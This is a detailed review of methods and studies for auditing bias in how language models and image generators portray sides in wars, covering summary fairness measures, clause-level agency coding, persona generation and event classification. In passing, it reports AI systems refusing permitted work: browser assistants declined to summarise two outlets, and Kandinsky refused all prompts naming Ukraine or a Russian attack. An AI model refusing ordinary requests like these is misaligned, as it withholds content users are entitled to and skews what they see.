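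Finally, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. In those with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This result is a correlation and has the same weakness as Chupilkin's, since countries with less press freedom also differ from those with more in many other ways.

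The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause. It compared the effects of training on scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the model more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles did so most. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. This is roughly what one would expect if a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the way companies train commercial models.

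*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English and found DeepSeek more biased towards Beijing's position in English, the opposite of what state media in Chinese training text should produce. The paper suggests that the developer may have tuned DeepSeek's English answers for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative. Refusals could also explain the result, because Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek often refuses political questions in Chinese, and a refusal may leave no biased answer to count.

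None of this yet explains the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian. Russia is not among the 37 countries, and the training experiment used only Chinese material. A direct test would be to train one copy of an open model on Russian state media and another on independent Russian journalism about the same events, then give both copies Chupilkin's 20 statements in Russian. Li and colleagues' collection from 136 countries could supply the state media for this test and similar ones in other languages.

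## Checking a summary against its sources

A summary of supplied documents is much easier to audit for unequal visibility than a chatbot's answer from memory, because the auditor has the same documents as the model. If someone gives a model ten articles about a battle, the auditor can list the facts in them and count how many of each side's the summary leaves out. When a chatbot answers from memory, outsiders can't see the text it learned from, so they can't tell what it could have mentioned and didn't.

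The auditor also needs a rule for how much of each side the summary should include, and the same summary can pass one common rule and fail another.

### Shares of the summary and coverage of the sources

Two of these rules concern each side's share of the summary. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, define them for summaries made of selected tweets, but they work for sentences too:

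Equal representation: share of group k = 1 / K

Proportional representation: share of group k = n_k / n

Here K is the number of groups, n_k is the number of source documents from group k, and n is the total number of source documents.

Suppose six articles from side A's press all report that shelling destroyed a hospital, four from side B's press all report that a missile hit a market, and the summary has one sentence about each event. The summary meets equal representation, because each side gets half, but fails proportional representation, which requires 60 per cent for A and 40 for B. It still includes the main fact of every article. To reach 60/40, it would need something like three sentences on the hospital and two on the market, and those sentences would mostly repeat each other.

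Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, introduced two measures that avoid this problem. They first split the summary into simple sentences. A model trained to judge whether one text implies another then estimates how likely each article is to support each sentence. An article's coverage is the average of these probabilities, or roughly the share of the summary that the article supports. Equal coverage (EC) compares the groups within one summary:

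EC = (1/K) × Σ |c_k − c|

where c_k is the average coverage of group k's articles, c is the average coverage of all the articles, and Σ adds up the groups. Lower is fairer. In the example, every article supports one of the two sentences, so every coverage is 0.5 and EC is zero.

Now suppose the ten articles all report different facts. Each of the summary's six sentences comes from a different article, five of them from A's six articles and one from B's four. The summary covers 83 per cent of A's articles and 25 per cent of B's, a gap of 58 percentage points. But EC is only 0.049, because each covered article supports one of the six sentences. Auditors who use EC should therefore also report the plain percentages, since few readers would guess that a summary with an EC of 0.049 can leave out three quarters of one side's articles.

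Coverage parity (CP) looks for a tilt across many summaries:

CP = (1/K) × Σ |average of (c_i − c) over all articles i from group k|

where c_i is the coverage of one article and c is the average for the set it belongs to. Differences in opposite directions cancel out. If a model summarises 100 battles and always favours A as in the last example, EC and CP are both 0.049. If it favours A in 50 battles and B in 50 mirror-image ones, the average EC is still 0.049 but CP is zero. Each summary is as lopsided as before, but the model doesn't consistently favour one side.

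Coverage measures let one sentence cover every outlet that reports the same thing, which matters in wars. Suppose A's six outlets all print the same government statement, while B's four report four different attacks. A summary with one sentence for the statement and one for each attack has an EC of zero, although B gets 80 per cent of the space. This prevents a government from gaining space by having many outlets print the same text. The result would be worse if six reporters had independently confirmed the same massacre, because their agreement is evidence. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the outlets repeated one text or confirmed the event independently.

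### Equal coverage and coverage parity in thirteen models

Li and colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news, using 300 sets of documents from each of five collections. Most models gave too much weight to right-leaning articles in the news collection with political labels, but all of them gave too much weight to left-leaning tweets. A bias measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

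Which model was fairest also depended on the measure. Gemma 2 27B did best on equal coverage and Llama 2 70B on coverage parity. Claude 3 Sonnet, the fairest model according to the paper's abstract, did well on both measures but came first on neither. All of these models are now old.

Sentences picked at random from the articles did surprisingly well. Their EC was 0.078 on the political news, the same as the best model's, and 0.018 on a second news collection, where the best model's was 0.112. These low scores probably reflect low coverage rather than fairer selection. A sentence taken from one article often has little support in the others, so coverage is low for both groups and the gap between them is small. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't compare the EC of a detailed summary with that of a general one.

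To check equal coverage against human judgement, the researchers chose 25 summaries of product reviews on which it and proportional representation gave different results. Three people judged each summary, and their judgements matched equal coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in eight. This supports the new measure, but each summary covered only eight short reviews, and it is much easier to tell whether a review is positive than which side of a war an article favours.

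When summarizing the reviews, almost all the models also gave extra weight to whichever opinion was already in the majority. If they do the same with war reports, their summaries will exaggerate any imbalance in the sources.

### The 2026 evaluation of news summaries

The fullest test on political news so far is from April 2026. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, collected 742 American news articles about 181 events. Each event had at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, according to ratings by AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets. Thirteen downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised the articles on each event. The researchers scored the summaries on five measures:

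- Neutralisation is the share of sentences with a neutral tone.
- Equal fairness is the gap between the largest and smallest shares of left, centre and right sentences, as labelled by a classifier.
- Ratio fairness is the distance between the mix of leanings in the sources and the mix in the summary.
- Entity coverage is the share of the people, places and organisations named in the sources that the summary also names.
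- Entity sentiment is how far the tone towards the most frequently named entities differs from the tone in the sources.

| Gemma 3 model | Neutralisation (higher is better) | Equal fairness (lower is better) | Ratio fairness (lower is better) | Entity coverage (higher is better) | Entity sentiment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.410 | 0.538 | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.342 |
| 4B | 0.405 | 0.586 | 0.409 | 0.092 | 0.308 |
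| 12B | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.287 |
| 27B | 0.452 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.091 | 0.296 |

The 12B model (about 12 billion parameters) is the best of the four on every measure except ratio fairness, where it is the worst. In the other two families also, the model with the best equal fairness has the worst ratio fairness.

This apparent conflict between equal and ratio fairness may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. The two ideas of fairness call for the same shares in 75 of the 181 events, because each of those events had exactly three articles, one of each leaning. For equal fairness, the classifier labelled each sentence. For ratio fairness, it classified the whole summary at once, and the researchers treated its confidence in each label as that leaning's share of the text. But a classifier can be 90 per cent confident that a summary leans right without 90 per cent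 of the content leaning right, so the ratio fairness scores are weaker evidence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best balance of fairness and cost. In each family, a medium-sized model was best or joint best on both entity measures, often by a small margin. But the largest Qwen model had the most neutral tone and the best equal fairness in its family. The results show that the largest model isn't always the fairest, but they provide little evidence about the strongest current models, which the researchers didn't test.

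When the sources were evenly balanced, centrist content made up only 4 to 22 per cent of the summaries, compared with 33 per cent in an even split. A comparable summary of a war might quote both armies and leave out the UN monitors. The classifier could account for part of the shortfall, since it may rarely label any single sentence as centrist. Running it on the sentences of the source articles would show how much.

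### Which remedies worked

Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked for fairness. The prompt with the most consistent results gave detailed guidelines, such as identifying each viewpoint and adding no opinions. The prompt that told the model each publisher's leaning produced the worst summaries by the usual quality scores. None of the prompts did much to preserve the sources' tone towards particular people, and entity coverage fell in all three model families. A prompt meant to balance viewpoints could therefore remove more of the people and places from a report on a war. Having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries gave mixed results, and it made most scores worse with Gemma.

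Further training has worked better, though it was tested on reviews and tweets. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, generated extra summaries after removing a tenth of the documents from the group that the model had favoured or neglected. They then trained the model to prefer the fairest version. Across three small models, this reduced the coverage parity score, which measures consistent tilt across summaries, by 62 to 73 per cent. It reduced the equal coverage score, which measures unevenness within individual summaries, by only 12 to 21 per cent. Summary quality held up, whereas prompting for fairness reduced it sharply in two of the three models.

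### What readers consider fair

Shandilya and colleagues asked six readers to judge 21 summaries, each made of 15 tweets from a set of 50. For tweets about the 2016 US election, the readers' verdicts closely followed the balance between pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets. For tweets about the MeToo movement, the balance between male and female authors did not affect their verdicts. The readers considered whether the summary represented the various opinions, and they couldn't tell from the text who had written each tweet.

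A standard quality score, based on word overlap with summaries written by people, barely detected unfairness. A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about as well as one with six of each. The researchers then had the readers list every distinct opinion and rate how well each summary represented it. The more unequal these ratings were, the larger the share of readers who called the summary very unfair, a strong correlation (0.74 to 0.94). The same six people supplied both the ratings and the judgments of unfairness, which weakens this evidence.

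The MeToo result is still a useful warning for audits of war coverage. An Israeli newspaper may report Palestinian deaths, so sorting articles by the outlet's country can miss what a reader would notice. The auditor should also sort the facts by whose losses or claims they concern.

### Accurate summaries with missing facts

The largest audit of summaries in everyday products, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), measured the accuracy of summaries that the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge and Comet wrote of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. On average, the source article supported 82.8 per cent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 per cent. The other 14.7 per cent contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, which was often accurate background. Accuracy varied by at most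 about five percentage points between topics, which included the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

An auditor can't detect omissions from these figures. Every sentence of a summary can be correct even if it mentions only one side's deaths when the article reports deaths on both sides. Added background can also be one-sided, for example if the assistant explains who runs the health ministry that issued one side's death toll but gives no such background for the other side's toll. An auditor can count such additions separately for each side.

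Changes of tone can also be uneven. The browsers' summaries toned down 41 per cent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23 per cent of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect how the articles express praise and criticism. They left out two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them. This was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but an audit of visibility should count such refusals, because they keep all of an outlet's articles out of the summaries.

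Even a summary that covers every source can use passive wording that hides who did the killing, which none of these measures would detect.

### Comparing the sources with the events

A faithful summary reproduces any imbalance in its sources. On 1 September 2024, an Israeli strike on a school sheltering displaced people killed 11 Palestinians, a day after Israeli forces recovered the bodies of six hostages. Over that day and the next, AlShebli and colleagues counted 181 stories about Israelis and five about Palestinians in the BBC, CNN and the New York Times. A summary in the same proportions would be 97 per cent about Israelis. The researchers chose this date because major events on both sides coincided, so it is an extreme case. But over the whole first year of the war, Israeli children were the subject of 43 to 51 per cent of these outlets' stories about individual children, although 38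 Israeli and about 14,000 Palestinian children died in that year.

An auditor can separate the sources' imbalance from the model's in two steps. The first compares the sources with an event record, and the second compares the summary with the sources. In this invented example, the record lists 20 equally deadly attacks on each side's civilians:

| | Attacks on A | Attacks on B |
|---|---|---|
| In the event record | 20 | 20 |
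| In the articles | 16 (80% of the record) | 8 (40% of the record) |
| In summary 1 | 8 (50% of those in the articles) | 4 (50% of those in the articles) |
| In summary 2 | 6 (38% of those in the articles) | 6 (75% of those in the articles) |

For each side, the share of recorded attacks that reach the reader is

share in the articles × share of those that the summary keeps

Summary 1 includes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the recorded attacks for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent for B. The model treated the two sides alike, so the whole imbalance came from the articles. Summary 2 includes 30 per cent of the recorded attacks on each side, but only because the model kept B's attacks twice as often as A's. Someone who asked for a summary of these articles could fairly call that bias, while someone who asked what had happened in the war might prefer it. An auditor who ran only the second step would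 pass summary 1 and fail summary 2, and one who compared the summaries only with the record would do the opposite.

This check has the same gaps as the event record, and the auditor still has to compare attacks of similar severity. The auditor must separately count any attacks the model adds from memory, because they were not in the articles. If the system finds its own sources through web search, the auditor should save the retrieved pages and compare them with the record too, since the search results can favour one side before the model writes anything.

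No published audit appears to have done both steps for a war. AlShebli and colleagues did the first for four news outlets but didn't test any model's summaries. Xia and colleagues did part of the second, checking whether the articles supported the summaries but not what the summaries left out, and they used no event record. Both studies cover CNN and the New York Times from January to early October 2024. Xia and colleagues have published their data, so another team could check which recorded attacks appear in those articles and which of those the summaries mention. That first test would take little work, but each summary covers a single article, so it couldn't show how a model chooses between the two sides' reports when it combines them.

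## Coding who acts, who suffers and who is called a threat

A model can mention a party often and still portray it only as a victim or a danger. Suppose a chatbot describes a war between two countries. In its account, one country's government negotiates, warns and retaliates, while people in the other country flee, starve and die. The second country's fighters appear only as a "growing threat". That country might get more mentions, but readers would learn nothing about what its leaders want, what they have offered or why anyone there is fighting.

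An auditor has to code what each party does in the text, and *The Grammar of Asymmetric Visibility* (Startari, 2026) proposes a way to do so. The paper uses the term "asymmetric visibility" for AI-written text that keeps dominated, occupied or sanctioned societies visible but weakens their grammatical agency, which is how far the sentences present them as doing things.

### Startari's measures

The unit is the clause, which is roughly one verb with its subject and objects. For each clause, the coder records which parties it mentions, what role each one has, and whether the clause names whoever was responsible. These invented clauses about a war between D and S show the main roles:

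| Clause | D | S |
|---|---|---|
| D's army shelled a market in S. | Agent | Acted on |
| Forty people in S's capital died in the shelling. | Not mentioned | Victim, with no agent named |
| S's negotiators rejected the ceasefire. | Not mentioned | Agent |
| D's president warned of the danger from S's militias. | Agent | Threat |

The main measure is

Agency-Preservation Rate = clauses in which the party is an agent / all conflict-related clauses that mention the party

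In the table, D's rate is 2 out of 2 and S's is 1 out of 4. A party counts as an agent if it acts, decides, makes a claim, resists, governs or bears responsibility, even if the description is unfavorable. "S's militia massacred the villagers" would therefore raise S's rate.

Startari adds two conversion rates. The Victim-Object Conversion Rate measures how often a subordinated party appears mainly as casualties, refugees or people in need, without any political role. The Risk-Object Conversion Rate measures how often a text recasts such a party's political claims as matters of security or extremism, for example by calling a protest "unrest". The Asymmetric Visibility Index is meant to combine these measures. It rises when a text presents dominant powers as actors and subordinated parties as victims or risks, and when the wording obscures who was responsible for a dominant power's violence.

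A clause can properly leave out the agent when nobody knows who acted. Startari therefore proposes two kinds of control. In one, the military ordered a strike according to the source, and the model's version should keep the military as the agent. In the other, nobody has established who caused an explosion according to the source, and the model shouldn't name a culprit. Startari also suggests running identity swaps and having at least two people independently code a sample of the answers.

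### What a 40-point gap can hide

Suppose an auditor codes a model's history of the war between D and S. D is the agent in 28 of the 40 clauses that mention it, and S in 15 of 50. S gets more mentions but much less agency, which is the pattern Startari describes. The auditor then looks separately at the clauses about things each party did:

| | D | S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, out of all clauses that mention the party | 28 of 40 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
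| Agent, out of clauses about things the party did | 28 of 32 (88%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 4. When S did something, the model nearly always presented S as doing it. S's overall rate is low because most clauses that mention S describe things that happened to it, such as a family being bombed, and a fair description of those events could not present S as the agent.

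The auditor can split the gap with the method used earlier to adjust for severity. Eighty per cent of the clauses that mention D are about D's own acts. If the same were true of S, its rate would be 0.8 × 83, or about 67 per cent. The wording therefore accounts for about 3 of the 40 points, and the kinds of event described account for the other 37.

The Agency-Preservation Rate doesn't control for this difference and can't show whether it came from the war or from the model. The 37 points are a legitimate difference if D did most of the attacking, but they could be bias if S also launched offensives, held elections and proposed ceasefires, and the model left them out. To find out, the auditor has to compare the text with its sources or with an event record.

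The gap between the two rates can narrow when the text gets worse. Suppose ten of D's 28 agent clauses describe attacks on S's civilians, and the model rewrites them as "a strike killed civilians in S". These clauses no longer mention D, so D's rate falls to 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent, while S's stays at 30 per cent. The gap narrows from 40 points to 30, although the text now omits who carried out ten attacks. Startari lists a separate rate for deleted agents that would detect this, but doesn't explain how much it should count in the index.

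A safer method starts with the attacks in the source whose perpetrators are known. Suppose the source describes 50 attacks by each side and names the attacker every time. If the summary mentions all 100 but names the attacker in 30 of D's attacks and 45 of S's, it leaves out the attacker in 40 per cent of D's attacks and 10 per cent of S's. The number of attacks each side carried out can't explain that gap. This method applies Startari's known-agent control to a whole document.

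### Strengths and gaps of the proposal

Clause coding can detect faults that a sentiment score would miss. "The suffering of S's families is heartbreaking" is sympathetic to S, and a page of such sentences could seem to favour S while leaving out who bombed the families and what S's politicians were asking for. Another person can also check the counts from clause coding line by line, whereas the framing scores in *Poli-Bias* depend on a judge model's reading of whole answers.

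One weakness is that Startari decides in advance which parties are dominant and which are subordinated. In the proposed tests, Israeli institutions, the United States and internet platforms are dominant, while Palestinians, Iranians and "anti-imperial" speakers are subordinated. Startari defines both conversion rates only for subordinated parties, so they couldn't detect a model portraying Israelis purely as victims of the Hamas attack, or Israel purely as a danger to its neighbours.

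*Algorithmic Empire* (Startari, August 2026) partly corrects this by making the labels depend on the relationship. Iran, for example, has coercive power at home and in its region but is the weaker party when the United States imposes sanctions on it. The paper also measures how the model's text differs from its source, and specifies results that would count against the theory, such as finding the same asymmetry in the source or the opposite one under matched conditions. An auditor could instead drop the labels, calculate every rate for both parties and report the differences.

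The May paper gives a formula for the Agency-Preservation Rate but none for the index. It describes what should raise or lower the index without assigning weights, so two auditors could code every clause identically and still rank the same models differently.

Startari also reports no coded model outputs. The paper's "demonstration" describes answers that a model "may" produce about Palestine and Iran, and lists the results to expect if the theory is right. Startari accepts that a low index would also be important. The proposal is a hypothesis with an unfinished method for testing it, not evidence that any particular model treats Palestinians or Iranians this way.

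### Finding assailants and victims automatically

Coding thousands of clauses by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to automate similar work on news reports. For *Beyond the Battlefield*, Kaur and Arora (2025) collected about 22,000 English-language articles on the war in Gaza, published between October 2023 and February 2024. The articles came from American, British and Middle Eastern outlets, none of them Israeli or Palestinian. One program used FrameNet, a catalogue of situations and the roles people play in them, to find descriptions of attacks and identify the assailant and the victim.

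Terms for Hamas appeared as the assailant more often than terms for Israel in American and British coverage, and less often in Middle Eastern coverage. An auditor could run such a program on a chatbot's answers and also count the attacks they describe with a victim but no assailant. The counts from news coverage don't show which outlets were unfair, because both Hamas and Israel carried out attacks in those months and Kaur and Arora did not compare the coverage with an event record.

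They also had a language model search about 9,000 of the articles for signs of what the peace researcher Johan Galtung called war journalism, such as demonising language and a focus on elites. For each sign, the model had to supply the exact excerpt, its target and a reason. In the model's annotations, Middle Eastern outlets often portrayed Palestinians as the victims, while Western outlets more often portrayed Israeli citizens, hostages and the Jewish community as victims.

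A third tool labelled the broad frames in each article, such as security or health, and it is the only one with a measured error rate. On American articles that people had already labelled, its average precision was 0.39 and its average recall 0.58, so about six in ten of the labels it assigned were wrong and it missed about four in ten of the correct ones. Precision for the security frame was only 0.30, so the finding that Middle Eastern outlets emphasised security more is weak.

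Kaur and Arora read some of the outputs on the signs of war journalism and judged them faithful to the articles, but give no figures. Asking the model for excerpts makes this check easier, but reading them can reveal only false alarms, not the demonising phrases that the model missed. The study also gives no error rate for the assailant and victim roles, though these are the most relevant to an audit of agency.

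### Agency follows victories and attacks

If agency partly reflects events, texts should show the winners of battles acting more than the losers. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, found this pattern in Wikipedia. They translated into English 16,058 articles from 20 language editions, covering 2,542 battles in wars since 1900. They used software to extract who did what to whom, and a word list to score the verbs for power, agency and sentiment. In "Jack trapped Alice", for instance, Jack has more power and agency than Alice. They then compared the scores for each language community's own side with those for its enemies.

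The gap in agency between a community's own side and the enemy correlated at 0.92 with the share of battles the community's side had won. The Japanese edition, whose side won 61 per cent of its battles, gave that side much more agency than the enemy. The Arabic and Vietnamese editions, whose sides won 31 and 32 per cent, gave their own sides less agency than the enemy. An auditor who didn't account for who had won would probably mistake some of these differences for national bias.

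Victories don't fully explain why editions differ in how much agency they give their own side. After the researchers controlled for the result of each battle and for editing patterns, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions still favoured their own side's agency more than the English edition did, and the Arabic, Vietnamese and Ukrainian editions did so less. The result of a battle is a crude control, though, because it doesn't show who attacked or how one-sided the fighting was. Editions in languages not tied to either side described a battle in similar ways, so they might serve as a rough baseline for how much agency an account of that battle gives each side.

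The human check covered 50 extracted phrases in each of four languages. Agreement on power and agency didn't differ significantly between the languages, but a sample this small would reveal only large differences. Agreement on sentiment was lower. Xia and Gomez-Zara acknowledge that nobody measured how accurate the whole process was on the full collection.

Forecasts about Ukraine show that being the agent isn't necessarily flattering. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 444 texts in which four models reasoned about questions from a betting market. Russia was the grammatical subject 60 to 66 per cent of the time. The phrase "advance into" occurred 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near a mention of Ukraine. The models considered 60 times what would happen if Russia succeeded, but never what would happen if Ukraine did.

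Khandoga and colleagues interpret this as a slant against Ukraine, because the texts treat Russian success as the normal course of events. But 65 of the 111 questions were about territory, typically whether Russia would capture a certain town by a certain date, and any answer has to discuss Russian advances. Counting subjects separately for the other 46 questions, which were about diplomacy, would show how much of the pattern came from the wording of the questions.

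The same study has better evidence of a slant. Adding English-language news to the prompts often raised the models' forecasts of Russian capture, and 64 to 72 per cent of these increases were in the wrong direction when judged against later market prices. Market prices are an imperfect reference, but researchers can use them to find errors in a forecast, which they can't do by counting grammatical subjects.

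### Generated Palestinian and Israeli characters

When a model invents a person, no source determines what the person does. Aizaz and Nguyen (2026), in *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, had five models complete short descriptions of Palestinians and Israelis. A typical prompt began "I recently met a Palestinian child" and left blanks for age, home, job, social class and appearance. The researchers varied whether the person was a child or an adult, whether the prompt mentioned the war in Gaza, and which of five roles the model wrote in, such as journalist or UN peacekeeper. They collected 3,200 profiles across 640 conditions per model.

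The models almost always made Israelis middle-class and split Palestinians between the lower and middle classes. When the prompt mentioned the war, most models moved Palestinians mainly into the lower class, while Israelis stayed middle-class. Palestinians in these wartime outputs collected scrap metal or carried water, though several models also made some of them doctors, nurses or paramedics. Israelis were often software engineers, designers or entrepreneurs whether or not the prompt mentioned the war. Words for exhaustion became more common for both groups when it did, but more so for Palestinians. The role assigned to the model made little difference to these results.

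#### Telling the models to be fair

Aizaz and Nguyen then repeated the test with an instruction to avoid harmful assumptions and stereotypes. Gender changed most clearly, although the two nationalities had differed more in other ways. GPT-4.1's share of male characters fell from 76 to 45 per cent. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 replaced most of their male characters with female and non-binary ones, although men were already a minority in both models' profiles.

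Many characters also became students, which avoided an insulting job but didn't give them a profession. When the prompt didn't mention the war, the instruction produced more Palestinian professors and software engineers. When the prompt mentioned the war, Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced water carriers, Qwen still produced scavengers, and the class difference often remained.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices. With the instruction, all five explanations used words such as "bias", "stereotype" and "diverse" more often, even though the profiles changed in different ways and some differences remained. An auditor should therefore score the characters themselves and give little weight to a model's statement that it avoided stereotypes.

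#### Stereotype or description?

The poorer wartime profiles are partly reasonable. Aizaz and Nguyen cite figures showing that the war had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians and over 1,200 Israelis by December 2025, and they note that it forced many Palestinian children out of school and into work. Mentioning the war also shifted most of Gemini's Palestinian characters from West Bank cities such as Ramallah to Khan Younis, Rafah and Gaza City, where few people could have kept an ordinary job.

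Some of the patterns are harder to defend. Llama made every Palestinian child lower-class and every Israeli child middle-class, including in prompts that didn't mention the war. Even an accurate generalisation becomes a stereotype when a model applies it to everyone. The Israeli profiles are also inaccurate, whatever one thinks of the Palestinian ones, because official statistics put about a fifth of Israelis below the poverty line.

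Aizaz and Nguyen deliberately don't define a fair set of profiles, so their results show disparities but can't establish how much of each is bias. An auditor could compare the profiles with surveys of income and employment for the same places and months. The existing data could also help, because some prompts fixed the character's class in advance. If the models gave middle-class Palestinians worse jobs than middle-class Israelis, class couldn't explain the gap. Aizaz and Nguyen did not analyse how fixing the class affected the other answers.

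The blanks also limit what the study can show about agency. They cover the person's job and appearance, but not what the person wants, believes or has done about the war. Adding blanks for a decision and a political opinion would show whether the models portray people in both groups as doing more than working and suffering.

### Images of Ukrainian cities

Pictures can also leave out who acted. In *Generic visuality of war?*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) tested Midjourney, an American image generator, and Kandinsky, one developed by Sber, a majority state-owned Russian bank. In March 2024 they requested professional photos of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. They included the fictional NATO scenarios because a NATO attack on Ukraine features in Kremlin disinformation.

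Midjourney produced an image for every prompt, including those about NATO attacks that never happened. Kandinsky did so for only 51 per cent. It refused every request to show a Russian attack but drew some of the fictitious NATO attacks. Its filter also blocked some requests for cities "liberated" by Russia, so it did not simply follow the Kremlin's account.

Ruined buildings dominated the images from both models. People rarely appeared, and dead or wounded people almost never did, so most images showed neither victims nor perpetrators. A picture of a ruined street with no attacker, like the sentence "the city suffered heavy damage", leaves out who caused the damage. Kandinsky nearly always showed the city from above, as a drone would see it, while more than 30 per cent of Midjourney's images showed it from the view of someone standing in the street.

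Midjourney erred most clearly on cities that Russia had destroyed and then occupied, such as Mariupol and Popasna. When asked to show them under Russian occupation, it drew no destruction and mostly produced attractive, intact cities with Orthodox churches. The missing destruction is stronger evidence of a fault than the missing people, because photographs and satellite images show that these cities were destroyed.

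The audit can't compare how the models portray Russia and Ukraine as combatants because Kandinsky refused every prompt containing the word "Ukraine", so the researchers dropped Ukraine as an actor. They coded the images by hand but didn't report how often coders agreed, and they warn that random variation makes the smaller differences between prompts unreliable. Both models have probably changed since March 2024. Few people appeared in the images, possibly because the prompts were for photos of a city. Prompts for "residents of Mariupol during the Russian attack" and "soldiers attacking Mariupol" would better test whether an image generator leaves out the victims, the attackers or both.

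## Checking the labels given to violent events

When conflict analysts use a language model to label reports of violence, for example as battles or attacks on civilians, a program then adds up the labels by place, month and armed group. Most readers see only the totals. If these show 40 attacks on civilians by rebels and 10 by the army, an aid agency may use them to decide where its staff are safe, without anyone rereading the 50 reports. Razakason and colleagues note that machines already do most of the coding for some large event datasets, such as GDELT and POLECAT, while people do most of it for ACLED and UCDP.

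An auditor can check such labels against an event record. Hoffmann Muki and Olukunle Owolabi did this in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, presented at a conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2026. They took 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half involving state forces and half involving non-state groups such as rebels and militias. Each model had to assign each event to one of ACLED's six classes: violence against civilians, battles, explosions and remote violence, protests, riots, or "strategic developments", which include looting and important arrests.

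Four of the models were small and general-purpose: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Muki and Owolabi made two more by training existing models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. They based AfroConfliBERT on a classifier for texts about political conflict, and AfroConfliLLAMA on Llama. These two models labelled 94 to 97 per cent of events correctly, compared with 62 to 79 per cent for the general-purpose models.

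All the models were given ACLED's short notes on the events, not the original news reports. ACLED's researchers write the notes and also choose the labels, so a note may state exactly the facts that determine its label. The models could therefore be less accurate on raw news reports.

### When unequal rates are correct

The paper's main measure of actor bias is the statistical parity difference:

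SPD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = state) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = non-state)

Here A is the kind of actor, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model labels the event violence against civilians. Equalised odds also takes account of the true label, Y:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = state, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = non-state, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The case y = 1 compares true positive rates (the share of real attacks labeled as attacks), and the case y = 0 compares false positive rates (the share of other events wrongly labeled as attacks).

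*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) points out that a perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds. But a perfect classifier does not satisfy parity if the true rates differ. If 20 per cent of state events and 50 per cent of non-state events really are violence against civilians, the perfect classifier's parity difference is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) states more generally that when the true rates differ, only a useless classifier can satisfy both measures.

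These are the results for Nigeria. The last two columns give the state rate minus the non-state rate, and asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Model | Accuracy, all classes | Parity difference | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.972 | −0.307 | −0.040 | −0.006 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.970 | −0.317 | −0.066* | −0.008 |
| Mistral | 0.793 | −0.323 | −0.225* | −0.053* |
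| Llama | 0.785 | −0.364 | 0.000 | −0.177* |
| OLMo | 0.760 | −0.327 | −0.125* | −0.073* |
| Gemma | 0.654 | −0.182 | −0.012 | +0.026 |

Muki and Owolabi conclude from AfroConfliLLAMA's parity difference of −0.317 that even the adapted models have a severe bias in favour of state actors. Checking this requires the true rates of violence against civilians among state and non-state events. The paper doesn't print these rates, but a reader can estimate them from its other figures. ACLED labels 273 of the 1,000 events violence against civilians, and each kind of actor has 500 events, so the two rates must add up to 54.6 per cent. The adapted models are nearly always right, so the difference between the true rates must be close to the models' parity differences. The true rates are therefore about 12 per cent for state events and 43 per cent for non-state events, which means a perfect classifier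 would have a parity difference of about −0.31.

The parity difference splits exactly into three parts:

SPD = (TPR_n − FPR_n) × (p_s − p_n) + p_s × ΔTPR + (1 − p_s) × ΔFPR

Here s and n stand for state and non-state, p is the true rate, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the gaps in the last two columns of the table. The first part comes from the real difference between the events, and the other two come from unequal errors. For AfroConfliLLAMA, the parts are about −0.302, −0.008 and −0.007, so the real difference accounts for about 95 per cent of what the paper calls bias.

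The remaining result, a true positive gap of 6.6 points, is weak evidence of actor bias. Only about 60 of the state events were attacks on civilians, so the gap amounts to roughly four missed attacks. Its p-value is 0.026, but Muki and Owolabi test 24 such gaps, and about one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance. They also describe the state and non-state events as "identical tactical contexts", but they balanced the sample by actor without matching the events by what the actors did.

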